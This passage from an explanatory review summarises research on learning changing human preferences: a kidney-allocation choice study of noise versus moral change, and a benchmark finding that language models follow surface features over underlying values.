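Later work has added methods for learning from preferences that change. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, describe some that give more weight to recent choices and others that allow for random errors. Recent choices deserve more weight if someone has reconsidered, but not if they were tired when they chose, so a designer has to know why people's choices changed.

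Keswani and colleagues looked for the reasons by studying the judgements of 404 people, who each completed three to five sessions within two weeks. In each session, participants made 60 choices about which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including how many children depended on them, how many years of life they would gain and whether they had committed violent crimes. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session. On average, people changed their answers to these pairs about 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was difficult.

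Some of this was probably noise, and researchers can estimate how much because each pair appeared twice in a session. If Ruth contradicts herself 10% of the time within a session and 14% between sessions, only the extra 4 points are evidence that her views changed between sessions.

Keswani and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. A person's models agreed slightly less the further apart the sessions were (a correlation of −0.12). The 147 people whose answers and models were both fairly stable came to rely on fewer of the patients' features. They may have worked out what mattered most to them, or wanted to finish faster. Their choices would look the same in either case, so Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers need to collect people's reasons as well.

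For the 153 people who were unstable in both respects, an AI model trained on their own choices had an error rate 16 percentage points higher than for the most stable group. A system that learned from everyone this way would therefore serve some people much worse than others. The study doesn't show how such a system would handle the deeper changes in values that the panel studies followed over decades.

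### Telling a value from a habit

A system can also misunderstand a person whose preferences never change. For example, a patient might always choose doctors who explain the treatment options, and those doctors might all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that wrongly concluded the patient wanted family doctors would keep recommending them, including ones who explain nothing.

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested this problem in *Deep Value Benchmark* by showing language models 5, 20 or 40 choices by an imaginary user, in which a value and a surface feature always went together. For example, the user might always choose a formal assistant that avoids harm over an informal one that puts justice first. The models then had to predict whether the user would choose an informal assistant that avoids harm or a formal one that puts justice first. The values came from a list of moral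 duties and from Schwartz's ten values. Human raters had reliably distinguished them from the surface features.

The nine models followed the value 30% of the time on average, and each scored below the 50% expected from random guessing. More examples made no real difference, and larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to generalise the underlying value raised the average to 33%, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25%.

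The test is deliberately hard because the user's past choices fit both explanations perfectly, so a model that predicts from the surface feature has made no logical error. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to expect a model to predict from the value, and suggest that differences between models may be more useful than the raw score. It would also help to know how people do on the same questions. The nine models date from 2024 and early 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones, which may score differently.

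The models did much better when Ashkinaze and colleagues named the value behind the choices, so they seem to have had trouble inferring the value rather than recognising it. The patient may therefore get better recommendations if she tells the assistant that she wants a doctor who explains things, rather than leaving it to infer this from her past appointments.
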